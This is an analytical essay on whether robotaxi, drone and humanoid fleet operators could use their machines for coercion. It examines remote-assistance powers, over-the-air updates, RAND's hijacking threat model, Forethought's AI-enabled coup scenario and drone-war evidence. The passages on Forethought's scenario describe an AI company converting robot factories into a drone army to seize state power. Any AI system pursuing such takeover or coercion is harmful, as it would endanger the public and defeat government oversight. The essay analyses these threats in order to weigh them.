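# Could companies use their fleets of robots, drones and autonomous vehicles for coercion?

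## Robot fleets, who commands them, and what coercion means

A robot fleet is a group of machines that one company directs through shared software. Robotaxis, delivery drones and warehouse robots already work this way, and humanoid robots may follow. The fleet software dispatches the machines, monitors them, updates their programs and stops them when something goes wrong. Companies build these fleets to move people and goods, but they might also be able to use them for coercion, which means making a person, a rival or a government do something by threatening harm or loss. Whether they could depends largely on who can give the machines orders and how the machines respond.

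### From the server to the wheels

The best public account of who can give orders to self-driving vehicles, and which orders, comes from letters that companies sent in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from the truck company Aurora. Ryan McNamara answered for Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet, and Karen Steakley answered for Tesla.

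A trip begins with dispatch, when a rider requests a car in an app and the operator's software picks one and sends it a pickup point and a destination. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports that riders in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber, so their requests pass through a second company. An operator can also reduce its service through dispatch. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it will make fewer cars available if its remote staff have too much to do. If the dispatch link fails, cars receive no new trips, though a car already under way still has its destination.

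The onboard driving software steers and brakes. Waymo (2024) said the software keeps control at all times, even while it waits for a person to answer a question. According to an undated cybersecurity explainer under Waymo's name, the company isolates steering and braking from outside communication, and the car doesn't need a constant wireless connection to drive safely. Interiano made a stronger claim about Aurora's trucks, saying that neither staff nor outsiders can steer, brake or accelerate one remotely.

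Sometimes the software cannot handle a situation, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request to a remote assistance agent. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. An agent can answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software accepts or rejects the suggestion. McNamara wrote that in most cases the car resolves the problem before the agent replies. If the car loses contact with the agents, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

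Waymo's senior US team has one tool for moving a car, which prompts a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane on a fast road. By February 2026 the team had used it only in training. Tesla's staff can nudge a car forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. As a last resort they can drive it themselves, taking over at 2 mph or less and going no faster than 10 mph. For coercion, control over the locks and destination probably matters more than control over the steering. Steakley did not explain whether a rider can override either one.

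Every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its software would reject bad advice from remote agents, but his staff doubt it. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites a federal accident investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. This shows that the software can fail to reject bad advice, though it is poor evidence that agents could turn a car against someone. Outsiders cannot work out how often the software fails, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often agents intervene. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use actual teleoperation.

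Seventy people cannot drive 3,000 cars, so an operator that wanted the whole fleet to do something would use the systems that reach every car at once.

Maps and operating limits are the fastest of these. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. The same day Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from roads likely to flood, and it applied the change to all 3,791 affected vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Few cars could have visited a workshop in that time. The car's software evaluates an agent's suggestion, but it doesn't evaluate a new limit in the same way, because the limits are part of what it uses to drive. A car out of contact would presumably keep the limits it already had.

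New driving software takes longer to reach a fleet. Waymo began one release on 16 June 2026 and had it on every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An earlier fix, for behaviour around school buses, went out between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Companies commonly send such releases over the air, by radio or internet link, and sign them digitally with a secret key. The machine installs only software whose signature it can verify. Whoever controls the key and the update server can therefore change how the machine responds to every other order. A machine that cannot reach the server keeps running its old version. McNamara's letter does not cover dispatch or signing keys, which Markey did not ask about.

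The assurances about remote control are weakest against the operator itself, which writes the software and can rewrite it. Isolating the brakes from wireless signals guards against a hacker, and perhaps against a rogue agent, but does much less to stop the operator. The operator can also change the limits on its remote staff. Alongside the June release, Waymo made operational changes that gave its agents more capability when a car enters a freeway construction zone.

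### Maker, operator and owner

A fleet's operator commands it day to day, its maker builds the machines and usually signs their software, and its owner holds title to them. One robotaxi company may fill all or nearly all of these roles. Waymo makes the driving system, runs the service and owns every car in the two 2026 filings, but it buys the vehicles from other companies. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions vans from the Chinese brand Zeekr, which Waymo fits with computers and sensors. Delivery drone companies such as Zipline and Wing also run their own aircraft, and Amazon runs its own warehouse robots.

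A company that owns its whole fleet doesn't have private owners as a check on what it does with the vehicles. When a carmaker recalls cars it has sold, it has to notify the owners, who can put off the update or leave the car in the garage. Waymo told the regulator that it didn't need to notify owners because it owns the whole affected fleet. The regulator still gets a filing.

When a company sells a machine, control is divided between the buyer and the maker. The buyer of a private car, consumer drone or humanoid decides where it goes and when to switch it off, while the maker commonly keeps the update server and the signing key. The maker may therefore be able to change how the machine behaves, but it has no routine power to send it somewhere. To use the machines it has sold against a third party, it would have to persuade their owners or act without their knowledge. Tesla sells cars to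 the public but also runs a robotaxi service with its own staff. It also plans to sell humanoids, which Elon Musk was referring to when he spoke of a "robot army".

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. They have in mind criminals, terrorist groups or hostile states that hijack other people's machines. An operator does not need to break in, because it already sends the updates.

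A government, too, usually has to go through the operator to change what a fleet does. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, and that Waymo then halted freeway driving across the country.

### Coercion, brute force and denial

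Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, distinguished brute force from coercion in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes something directly, as when an army seizes a bridge without needing the cooperation of the people who held it. Coercion influences the target's choice by threatening harm that the target can avoid by giving way. The target must therefore know of the threat, believe it, and expect that giving way will bring relief. Harm already done is useful mainly as a sign of more to come, so Schelling thought the power to hurt was most successful when held in reserve.

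Suppose a robotaxi company uses brute force against a rival by parking fifty cars across its depot gate so that nothing can leave. The blockade becomes coercion if the company offers to move the cars once the rival drops a lawsuit, because it now comes with a demand.

Both versions are denial, meaning harm done by stopping, withdrawing or obstructing, without striking anyone. (Military writers often use the word to mean defeating an opponent's plan.) An operator can also deny by leaving. It might threaten to pull its cars out of a city unless the council drops a new fee, and the strength of that threat would depend on how much the city relied on the cars.

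A company can prepare for coercion in secret, but to coerce a target it must at some point make the target understand what it wants, though it does not have to tell anyone else.

### Latent capacity and how to measure it

Latent coercive capacity is a company's ability to coerce with assets it holds for another purpose, before it has taken any step to do so. Most large businesses have some. Conversion is any change of hardware, software or orders that turns a civilian machine to coercive use. To tell trivial cases from serious ones, it helps to ask how long conversion would take, how many machines it would reach, and whether outsiders would notice it beforehand.

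How quickly a company could turn its fleet to coercion depends on whether it needs new software. Withdrawing a service takes only an order. Waymo's filings suggest that it can impose new operating limits in a day and roll out finished driving software in about two weeks, but writing the software takes longer. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo committee began reviewing cases in which cars had driven into freeway construction zones, and the new release started going out eight weeks later. The problem still recurred. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A company with such difficulties should not expect to teach its cars complicated new behaviour in two weeks, though making them park in the wrong place would be much simpler.

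**Scale** is the number of machines that one decision can reach, relative to the place where they are. The table gives the latest figures for robotaxis. The city figures come from Herger, who took them from Bloomberg. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of Baidu's third-quarter results, gives cities and distance for Apollo Go but no total number of cars. Tesla's letter to Markey gives no fleet size either.

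| Fleet | Latest figure | Date | Service area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all driverless cars | 4,488 | November 2026 | United States | Rivers |
| Waymo, San Francisco | over 1,200 | September 2026 | over 860 km² | Herger |
| Waymo, Los Angeles | over 900 | September 2026 | over 310 km² | Herger |
| Waymo, Phoenix | over 500 | September 2026 | over 900 km² | Herger |
| Waymo, Austin | over 300 | September 2026 | over 390 km² | Herger |
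| Waymo, Atlanta | over 200 | September 2026 | over 260 km² | Herger |
| Baidu Apollo Go | 30 cities; over 390 million km driven | October 2026 | China and abroad | 杨 |

Waymo had just over 3,000 cars in February, and its fleet is growing fast. Stumpf cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. In November, with some six weeks left in the year, it was still about 3,500 cars short of the 2026 target, so that target looks doubtful.

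National totals are a poor guide to the pressure a fleet could put on a given street. The September figures work out at roughly three cars per square kilometre in Los Angeles, 1.4 in San Francisco and fewer than one in Phoenix. Fleets that sparse would struggle to block a city, but they have more than enough cars to block a bridge or a courthouse. Mobility also matters. A warehouse fleet, however large, poses no physical threat to anyone outside because it cannot leave the building. Its owner could threaten to stop it, but that would delay the owner's own parcels.

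**Visibility.** Waymo's April change to its maps left a public record in a recall filing dated 6 May, 16 days after the cars received the change. Waymo filed it because it decided that it had a safety defect to report. A change of orders that involves no defect leaves no recall filing, though other rules on updates may apply. Hardware is easier to see than software, at least for anyone who gets near the machine.

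### A taxi strike and a security firm

Under the definition, a taxi firm that takes its cars off the road until the city raises fares is using coercion by denial. Few people would call this coercion, and it is lawful in many places, but the definition should still include it because it describes a method, whether or not that method is legal or fair. If the same firm stopped work because it was losing money, its passengers would be just as stranded, but it would not be coercing anyone because it would be making no demand.

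Before the strike, the firm had a capacity for coercion that it hadn't used, and no inspector could have found it by looking at the cars. A robotaxi company could do the same thing with fewer people. It would need the cooperation of whoever runs dispatch, whereas the taxi firm has to persuade its drivers to stop work, and some of them may keep driving.

A security firm's guards are a harder case. The client pays for them to keep trespassers out by threatening to remove them, which is already coercion, so the guards' capacity for coercion is not latent at the client's gate. It is latent towards people they have no business threatening, such as people at a union meeting down the road or the client himself. Turning the guards against those people takes one improper order, and the guards already have the training and perhaps the weapons. A robotaxi has neither, so turning it to violence would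 take more work.

But guards can refuse the order, and they can talk about it afterwards. With a robot fleet, any refusal on grounds of conscience has to come earlier, from the people who write the software and approve its release.

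## The case that a civilian fleet is an armed force in waiting

Some researchers think a large civilian fleet could one day become something close to an army, because robots carry out whatever their software specifies, while soldiers can refuse an order. They expect capable machines that move around in public to become very numerous. One party can change what all the machines in a fleet do by changing their software. If all of this is right, whoever controls the software has an armed force at hand, even while the machines are doing civilian work such as delivering parcels.

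Different parts of the argument come from papers about different threats. A paper from RAND, a US research organisation, is about hijacked robots. One from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, is about coups by heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies. Neither is about a robotaxi or delivery company that turns its own fleet on someone, so each step of the argument needs checking before it is applied to such a company.

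### How many machines, and how capable

In a RAND paper, Vermeer and colleagues add up projections for autonomous cars, drones and mobile robots worldwide, and find that the total far exceeds the US federal workforce, civilian and military combined. They fear that the machines will vastly outnumber the officials meant to oversee them. But they compare a world total with one country's staff, and they count machines from many makers, which no single update could reach. The number of machines that one company controls matters more here, and Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, still has only thousands.

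The best argument that fleets will grow much larger is about cost. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) assumes that AI can do people's mental work at a competitive price, which is roughly what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means. Such an AI could also operate robots. A humanoid robot uses much the same parts as a car, so it should cost tens of thousands of dollars if produced at car-industry volumes. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

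Robots could then build more robots. Binder estimated how fast using US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated that a fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Starting from today's factories, robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested to the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that car factories could switch to making robots, much as factories switched to military goods in wartime.

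Binder concedes that current systems are "not close to AGI". Companies can build fleets of thousands, and perhaps tens of thousands, without AGI, but the fleets of millions he describes depend on it.

Some makers already design robots for both civilian and military work. Koetsier, in *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, describes Phantom, a humanoid that the start-up Foundation designed for factories, warehouses and, explicitly, the US military. The company hopes to build up to 50,000 by the end of 2027. In May 2026 it released footage of Phantom loading a mortar, and Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, writes that the robot "moves gingerly". A robot designed for both uses would need less conversion than a delivery robot, though Phantom doesn't yet look ready for military work.

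### RAND's hijackers

Vermeer and colleagues think that anyone who breaks into a robot's software can make it act in the physical world, and that the harm grows with what the robot can do. They call this a robotics "insider threat", because the machine is already inside the home, port or office. AGI would make the threat worse, because it could help an attacker break into many machines at once and could then run them intelligently. This is why they warn about software updates.

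Their table of possible effects runs from intimidation, through violence and considerable damage, to catastrophe. An individual criminal might use robots to stalk people and extort money, and at worst to cause a single mass-casualty event. An organised group might begin by threatening its opponents and end with a terror campaign or several mass-casualty attacks. A hostile state might use robots to stalk leaders and their families, and eventually to wage an insurgency or a general war. Their worked example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which machines carry explosives to fuel stores while driverless vehicles block the highways and keep out the emergency services.

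The table does not list the company that runs the robots as an attacker. Vermeer and colleagues come closest to considering that possibility when they write that China might gain insider threats "at scale" if Chinese firms became the main suppliers of robots to the United States. A maker that cooperated with its government would not need to hack its own products, but the adversary would still be the state.

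Some of the argument applies even more strongly to an operator that writes its own software, because it already has access to every machine and doesn't need AGI to break in. It also doesn't need AGI for cruder uses, such as parking cars across a road. The argument probably applies most easily to intimidation, because a drone that follows someone home every evening can frighten them without a weapon or much new software. It applies less well to the catastrophic cases, because those need machines that can improvise in a fight, and holding the key that signs software updates doesn't give an operator's machines that skill.

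The operator also has disadvantages that a hijacker does not. A hijacker could exploit a flaw shared by several makers' robots to take over all of them, but an operator controls only its own fleet. More importantly, a criminal who attacks with robots is less likely to be identified, while a company's cars carry its name. The company could claim that its fleet had been hacked, but this would be hard to believe once the company demanded something for itself, and without a demand it would not be coercing anyone.

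### Would RAND's remedies stop the operator?

Vermeer and colleagues suggest a range of rules for mobile robots. They designed the rules to guard against hijackers, so the table also covers what would happen if the operator were the adversary.

| Proposed rule | Effect on a hijacker | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates only by wire, at authorised charging stations | Stops malicious updates sent by radio | Small if the operator runs the stations: the change waits until the machines come in to charge |
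| Receivers that respond to keep-away signals near sensitive sites | Could keep a captured machine away from a refinery | Depends on whether the operator can make its software ignore the signal |
| Beacons that announce a machine's position and status | Helps people nearby, and authorised controllers, spot a stray machine | Depends on whether the operator can falsify the signal |
| An encrypted channel through which an authorised person can take over | Lets that person steer a hijacked machine to safety | Large if someone outside the company holds the access, none if only the company does |
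| Limits on speed, force and combinations of capabilities | Leaves less for the hijacker to misuse | The same, if the limits are in the hardware |

A rule requiring wired updates would make a hijacker's work much harder, but a company that owned its charging depots could probably still update a whole fleet within days. The rule would also delay safety updates. If it had covered maps when Waymo sent out its flood restrictions, each car would have kept its old map until it next plugged in.

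Of the proposed safeguards, limits on capabilities protect best against an owner with bad intentions. Vermeer and colleagues borrow a principle from computer security, that a system should have only the functions its job requires. Designers would leave out any arm, sensor or processor that a robot didn't need, and regulators would ask for a reason before a maker added one. They point out that a hacked Roomba can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. The same is true when the owner has bad intentions, because a software update can't give a Roomba arms. Vermeer and colleagues want to ban all civilian production and sale of the most dangerous combination, a generally capable robot that runs AGI and carries weapons.

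But the same principle conflicts with the main attraction of a humanoid, which is that one machine can do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues admit this, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They find few restrictions, if any, without an economic cost. They also doubt that inspectors could keep up with very large numbers of robots, and they warn that even law-abiding firms might follow the wording of a ban while evading its purpose. An operator with hostile plans would have more reason than most to do the same.

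### Nobody left to refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) contains the fullest argument about refusing orders. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or immoral orders has long limited what rulers can do. Machines that obey one person would remove that limit.

Tom Davidson, one of the paper's three authors, later applied the point to companies. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the interviewer asked whether an arms manufacturer had ever used its own weapons to seize power. Davidson knew of no case. One reason he gave was that a manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and the military trains those soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law. Another was that a country buys weapons from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire with each other. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for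 soldiers, and if one AI company's systems came to design all the weapons, that company would not need to conspire with other manufacturers.

An arms manufacturer has weapons but lacks people who will use them against their own country. It would have a complete force if it no longer depended on soldiers who could refuse. A robotaxi company already has obedient machines, but it would still have to arm them or find a way to use them that doesn't require weapons.

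Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that current drones are still largely remote controlled. He expects it to take decades before wars move too fast for human thought. As long as a machine needs a remote pilot, that pilot can refuse orders. Driverless cars depend less on people than military drones do, since most of them need no help most of the time.

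The engineers behind the software can refuse too, but Forethought expects AI to replace them, after which a chief executive could order changes without any employee knowing. Forethought proposes training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Such training would work better against a government that buys its AI from someone else than against a company that trains its own. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove some safeguards, though it thinks others would be harder to remove.

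### Musk's "robot army"

If a fleet obeys whoever controls the company, it matters who that is. Elon Musk raised this on a Tesla earnings call on 22 October 2025, after a shareholder asked about the challenges of bringing its humanoid robot, Optimus, to market. *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* (Fore, 2025) quotes him asking whether he would have "at least a strong influence" over "this robot army" if Tesla built it. He said he would not feel comfortable "wielding" the army without that influence.

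Musk was in a dispute over voting shares. Tesla's shareholders were due to vote on 6 November on a plan to pay him up to $1 trillion in stock. The plan could raise his stake from 13% to nearly 29% if he met targets that included 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation. ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise investors how to vote, had recommended rejecting it, and Musk called them "corporate terrorists". He wanted enough votes to sway the company, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025). He had made nearly the same request in early 2024, when he asked for about 25% of the votes. He mentioned AI and robotics then, but did not mention an army.

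Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army* gives a more sinister reading. It points out that Musk first said "control" and then changed it to "strong influence", and it suggests that the first word was the honest one. The article is openly hostile to him, and it transcribes the key phrase as "not control" where Fore has "not current control". Because its reading depends on a single word, it needs a more reliable transcript.

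The remark shows that the head of Tesla, which plans to build humanoid robots in great numbers, thinks votes at the company will decide who has influence over them. It is poor evidence that he intends to use them for force, since people call any large group an "army" and he was arguing for shares at the time. It is also not evidence of whether Optimus could fight. Electrek notes that people remotely operated the robots at one of Tesla's big launch events.

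Musk's own safeguard, that shareholders could still remove him, is worth taking seriously, but it is slow. Waymo took about two weeks to put new driving software on its whole driverless fleet, and shareholders of a large company usually need longer to organise a vote. A board can dismiss a chief executive faster if it finds out in time.

### From factory to arsenal

Most of the routes to a military coup that Forethought describes begin with a state that has already deployed autonomous weapons. One route, the most relevant to civilian machines, begins instead with a company becoming so dominant in industry that it has "capacity that could be rapidly converted into military force when challenged".

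In Forethought's illustration, an AI company automates its own research and replaces all its employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, uses the drones to "neutralise" key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state.

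The general-purpose robots in this story are workers and never fight anyone. The chief executive converts the output of their factories, not the robots themselves. So even the most dramatic version of the argument shows only that a company with enough automated factories could make an army, not that a delivery fleet already is one. Zipline's drones and Waymo's cars can't manufacture anything, so the scenario has little to do with them.

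Forethought says the scenario requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and can run robots that fully replace manual workers. It also requires one company to have a near monopoly on that AI. In April 2025, Forethought described the AI capabilities required as far beyond those of the time. Progress since then looks uneven. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, but his examples of robots' manual skills were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

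Davidson has been more cautious about private force than about other dangers. In April 2025 he treated it as one of three main threats, and Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, calls it "self-built hard power". A few months later he told AXRP that coups by companies were more speculative than coups by heads of state, because there is so little historical precedent. His closest example was the "banana republic", in which a US fruit company arranged for a poor country's military to stage a coup. In the same interview he said that a head of state's plan to set up automated weapons factories, perhaps as part of a military research project, would depend on "sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI. A company's plan to do this would depend on the same claims. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives his estimate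 for AI-enabled coups of every kind as 10% over the next 30 years, so his figure for companies alone must be lower.

The argument that industrial strength leads to military strength is also more convincing for countries than for companies. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. He is comparing states, as are Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast on how fast industry might grow. A state has its own territory and usually an army to protect its factories as they multiply, while a company has to build on land policed by a government that could intervene before the company's production doubles a second time.

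Forethought says that governments should oversee weapons development once AI makes it powerful enough, and that private actors should certainly not pursue it alone. That rule might come too late in Forethought's own scenario, in which the company develops no weapons until it needs them. To get earlier warning, a government would also have to watch general-purpose factories.

Forethought also argues that a plotter might need only a small force, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explains that soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince them that the rest of the army has already joined. This works because the plotters belong to the army and nobody can be sure how many others are with them. But a company's drones over the capital would look more like an invasion. Soldiers would have less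 reason to think their comrades were behind it, so the company would probably need enough force to defeat them or scare them off.

Coercion would require less than a coup. The chief executive in Forethought's story wants the government to drop its plan to break up his company, and he could try threatening the government before overthrowing it. He would need only enough force to make the break-up look too damaging to pursue. But the government would have to believe him, and it might respond to the threat by seizing the factories.

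## The case that fleets are weak weapons, and the case that their power lies elsewhere

Some people who study drones at war, and some who build robots, doubt that many obedient machines add up to force. The idea that a civilian fleet is nearly an army depends on that assumption. Political scientists who study economic networks point to a source of power other than force. They argue that whoever controls a service others depend on can coerce them by cutting them off, and can gain an advantage by watching them. None of these writers had company fleets in mind, so their arguments need checking against the machines that companies run.

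### Drones in three wars

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tested three common claims about drones: that they can slip past air defences, that they are cheap enough to make weak armies a match for strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. It found no support for any of these claims in the wars in western Libya (2019–2020), Syria (2011–2021) and Nagorno-Karabakh (2020), which some commentators had cited as proof of a drone revolution.

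In the 1960s, better sensors and guided missiles made the sky so dangerous that an aircraft had to avoid detection to survive. Air forces and air defences have competed ever since to find each other while staying hidden. Drones face the same competition, and an enemy can jam them or shoot them down. To use drones well, an army also needs ways to find targets, blind enemy radar and pass messages quickly, and skilled people to do all this.

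The claim about weak armies matters most here, because a company that confronted a government would usually be the weaker side. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the stronger side, Azerbaijan, relied on drones, while Armenia used few and, as a last resort, fired ballistic missiles. Calcara and colleagues list fewer than 300 Israeli-made drones on Azerbaijan's side, plus an unknown number from Turkey. Waymo has far more cars than that in San Francisco alone, but Azerbaijan had support that no robotaxi company has. Turkey supplied jamming units, aircraft to find targets, long-range artillery and troops to operate them, and Azerbaijani special forces went behind Armenian lines to mark targets with lasers.

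Azerbaijan used soldiers rather than drones to take the city of Shusha, whose fall led Armenia to surrender. About 400 of them walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach it, then fought some 2,000 Armenian troops at close range in the streets, in fog that kept the drones from helping. Cars and delivery drones could not seize and hold a ministry for a company either, because they cannot search a building or guard a prisoner.

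But coercion needs only a believable threat, whereas seizing a ministry is brute force. Calcara and colleagues quote the political scientist Amy Zegart, who argues that drones are so cheap, and put so few of a state's own people at risk, that the state could "keep shooting forever". A target that cannot hope to outlast the attacks has more reason to give in. This works less well for a company, which would risk losing its machines, its customers and probably its licence.

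The evidence also covers only large drones, those weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off, and only models in use before 2022. A delivery company's drones are much smaller. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, later drew on early experience in Ukraine, but their argument was again about large drones. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, considered many types of drone, which by then were everywhere over the front lines. She concluded in March 2024 that they had not fundamentally changed the character of war and would not decide who won in Ukraine. Drones have developed quickly since, so her conclusion is a weak guide to what they can do now.

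According to *The drone revolution?*, an academic article, analysts have split into believers and sceptics, with few taking a position in between. The findings from Nagorno-Karabakh suggest that a middle position is justified. Calcara and colleagues are sceptics, but they call drones a "significant force multiplier" when an army combines them with other weapons. Drones were also very effective against troops who failed to adapt. Armenian units moved in large groups, in the open and in daylight, and Armenia lost about a third of its tanks.

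A city council or a rival company is even less prepared than the Armenian army was. It has no radar or jammers, and its staff do not travel under camouflage. Armies adapt to drones, but that would do little to protect such a target on the first day. Calcara and colleagues suggest that a strong state can rescue an ally under drone attack by sending air defences, jamming equipment and trained crews. A national government could do the same for one of its cities if it was willing to jam signals and shoot down drones over the streets.

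### Depots, chargers and staff

Company fleets need support too. Electric cars and drones have to return to depots to charge, and workers have to clean, repair and load them. The depots are at known addresses, and their staff can refuse to work. Police could close the gates, and a government could ask the electricity supplier or the mobile network to cut the company off. Unlike an army, which guards its own bases, a robotaxi company relies on the police to protect its depots.

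Dependence on depots would limit a long campaign more than a short one. Patrolling a city for a month would mean charging every day, but blocking a bridge for an afternoon would not, since a parked car uses little power, and one with a flat battery is harder to move. Cutting the mobile network might not stop the fleet quickly either, because Waymo says its cars can drive safely without a constant connection. Dependence on depots also weakens threats of a long campaign, because a target who expects the campaign to fail within days has less reason to give in.

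### What a robot hand cannot feel

A humanoid robot could in principle open doors or restrain people, which cars and drones cannot do. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that one will have the necessary skill soon (*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, 2025).

The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla plan to train their robots on video of people doing manual tasks, hoping that a neural network will learn the skill from enough examples. Similar training produced today's speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks points out that in each of those cases engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what people need to understand it. They could do this because they already had good ways to record and transmit sound, pictures and text, but nobody has an equivalent for touch.

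Hands depend heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she takes four times as long, although she can still feel forces in the rest of her hand. A robot that learns only from video gets no information about touch. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

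Scientific American reports broad disagreement among roboticists about the timing. It contrasts Brooks's forecast with one by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who in March 2025 called it "a few-years-away problem". Both men have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, while Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over.

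Brooks may be underestimating how far training on video can go. Language models learned to write fluently from text alone, which he admits astonished him. A reader of his essay raised this objection but added that nobody has a collection of movement data comparable to the text on the internet.

Progress since then does not settle the matter. In August 2026, Binder gave folding laundry as one example of robots' manual skills. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says current methods suit that task because the hand only has to open and close, the robot can see whether its grip is good, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Restraining a struggling person would be much harder.

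If Brooks is right, general-purpose robots will not have the skilled hands they would need to build an army until the mid-2030s at the earliest. His argument most weakens Forethought's scenario, in which a company's robots do build one. It does much less to rule out cruder kinds of coercion that don't require dexterity, such as blocking a gate with a car.

Brooks also warns people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Today's humanoids keep their balance by pumping energy into their legs, and when one falls, the legs can hit a bystander hard. He estimates that a robot twice as tall needs at least eight times as much energy. A commenter who wrote as one of the makers of the humanoid Digit said that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a version that could work safely beside people in industry. Brooks told him not to expect it soon.

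This danger makes a humanoid frightening but a poor instrument of coercion, since it might fall on someone who had already given way.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that mostly penalised foreign companies, some of which may have had no presence in the United States. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how a state can exert power so far beyond its borders. They argue that economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most links, because everyone else is there, and so the hubs keep growing.

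Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and banks could hardly do without it.

Control over a hub gives a state two kinds of power. The **chokepoint effect** is the power to cut others off from the network or penalise them for using it. The **panopticon effect**, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch many, is the power to collect the information that passes through the hub. To use either, a state needs legal or physical control over the hub, as well as suitable laws and agencies. The United States could use the panopticon effect to spy on internet traffic because so much of it passed through American companies, but it could not use the chokepoint effect because it had no legal means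 of making those companies cut other countries off.

Farrell and Newman write about states. But the definition in Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) covers any "actor" able to exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage, so a company could qualify.

A robotaxi company has only a weak chokepoint as long as people have other ways to travel. Farrell and Newman make the same point about oil, which has so many sellers that no single point controls the market. They also explain that people find it hard to leave Facebook unless their friends leave too. A robotaxi passenger, however, can switch to a taxi without persuading anyone else to switch. The company would have much more power in a city that had lost its buses and taxis, or if it ran drones that carried blood to clinics that couldn't get it by road in time.

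Makers may have a better chokepoint than operators. A hospital or warehouse that has bought robots can usually get signed software only from the maker, and replacing the robots would be slow and expensive. If thousands of buyers depend on the same update server, that server is a hub much like SWIFT. The maker could threaten to withhold updates, or perhaps to send one that stops the machines.

The panopticon fits a fleet operator better because it does not require loyal customers. A robotaxi company knows where its passengers go, and its cars' cameras also record people who have never used the service and cannot easily avoid being recorded. The company could learn from these records without converting anything.

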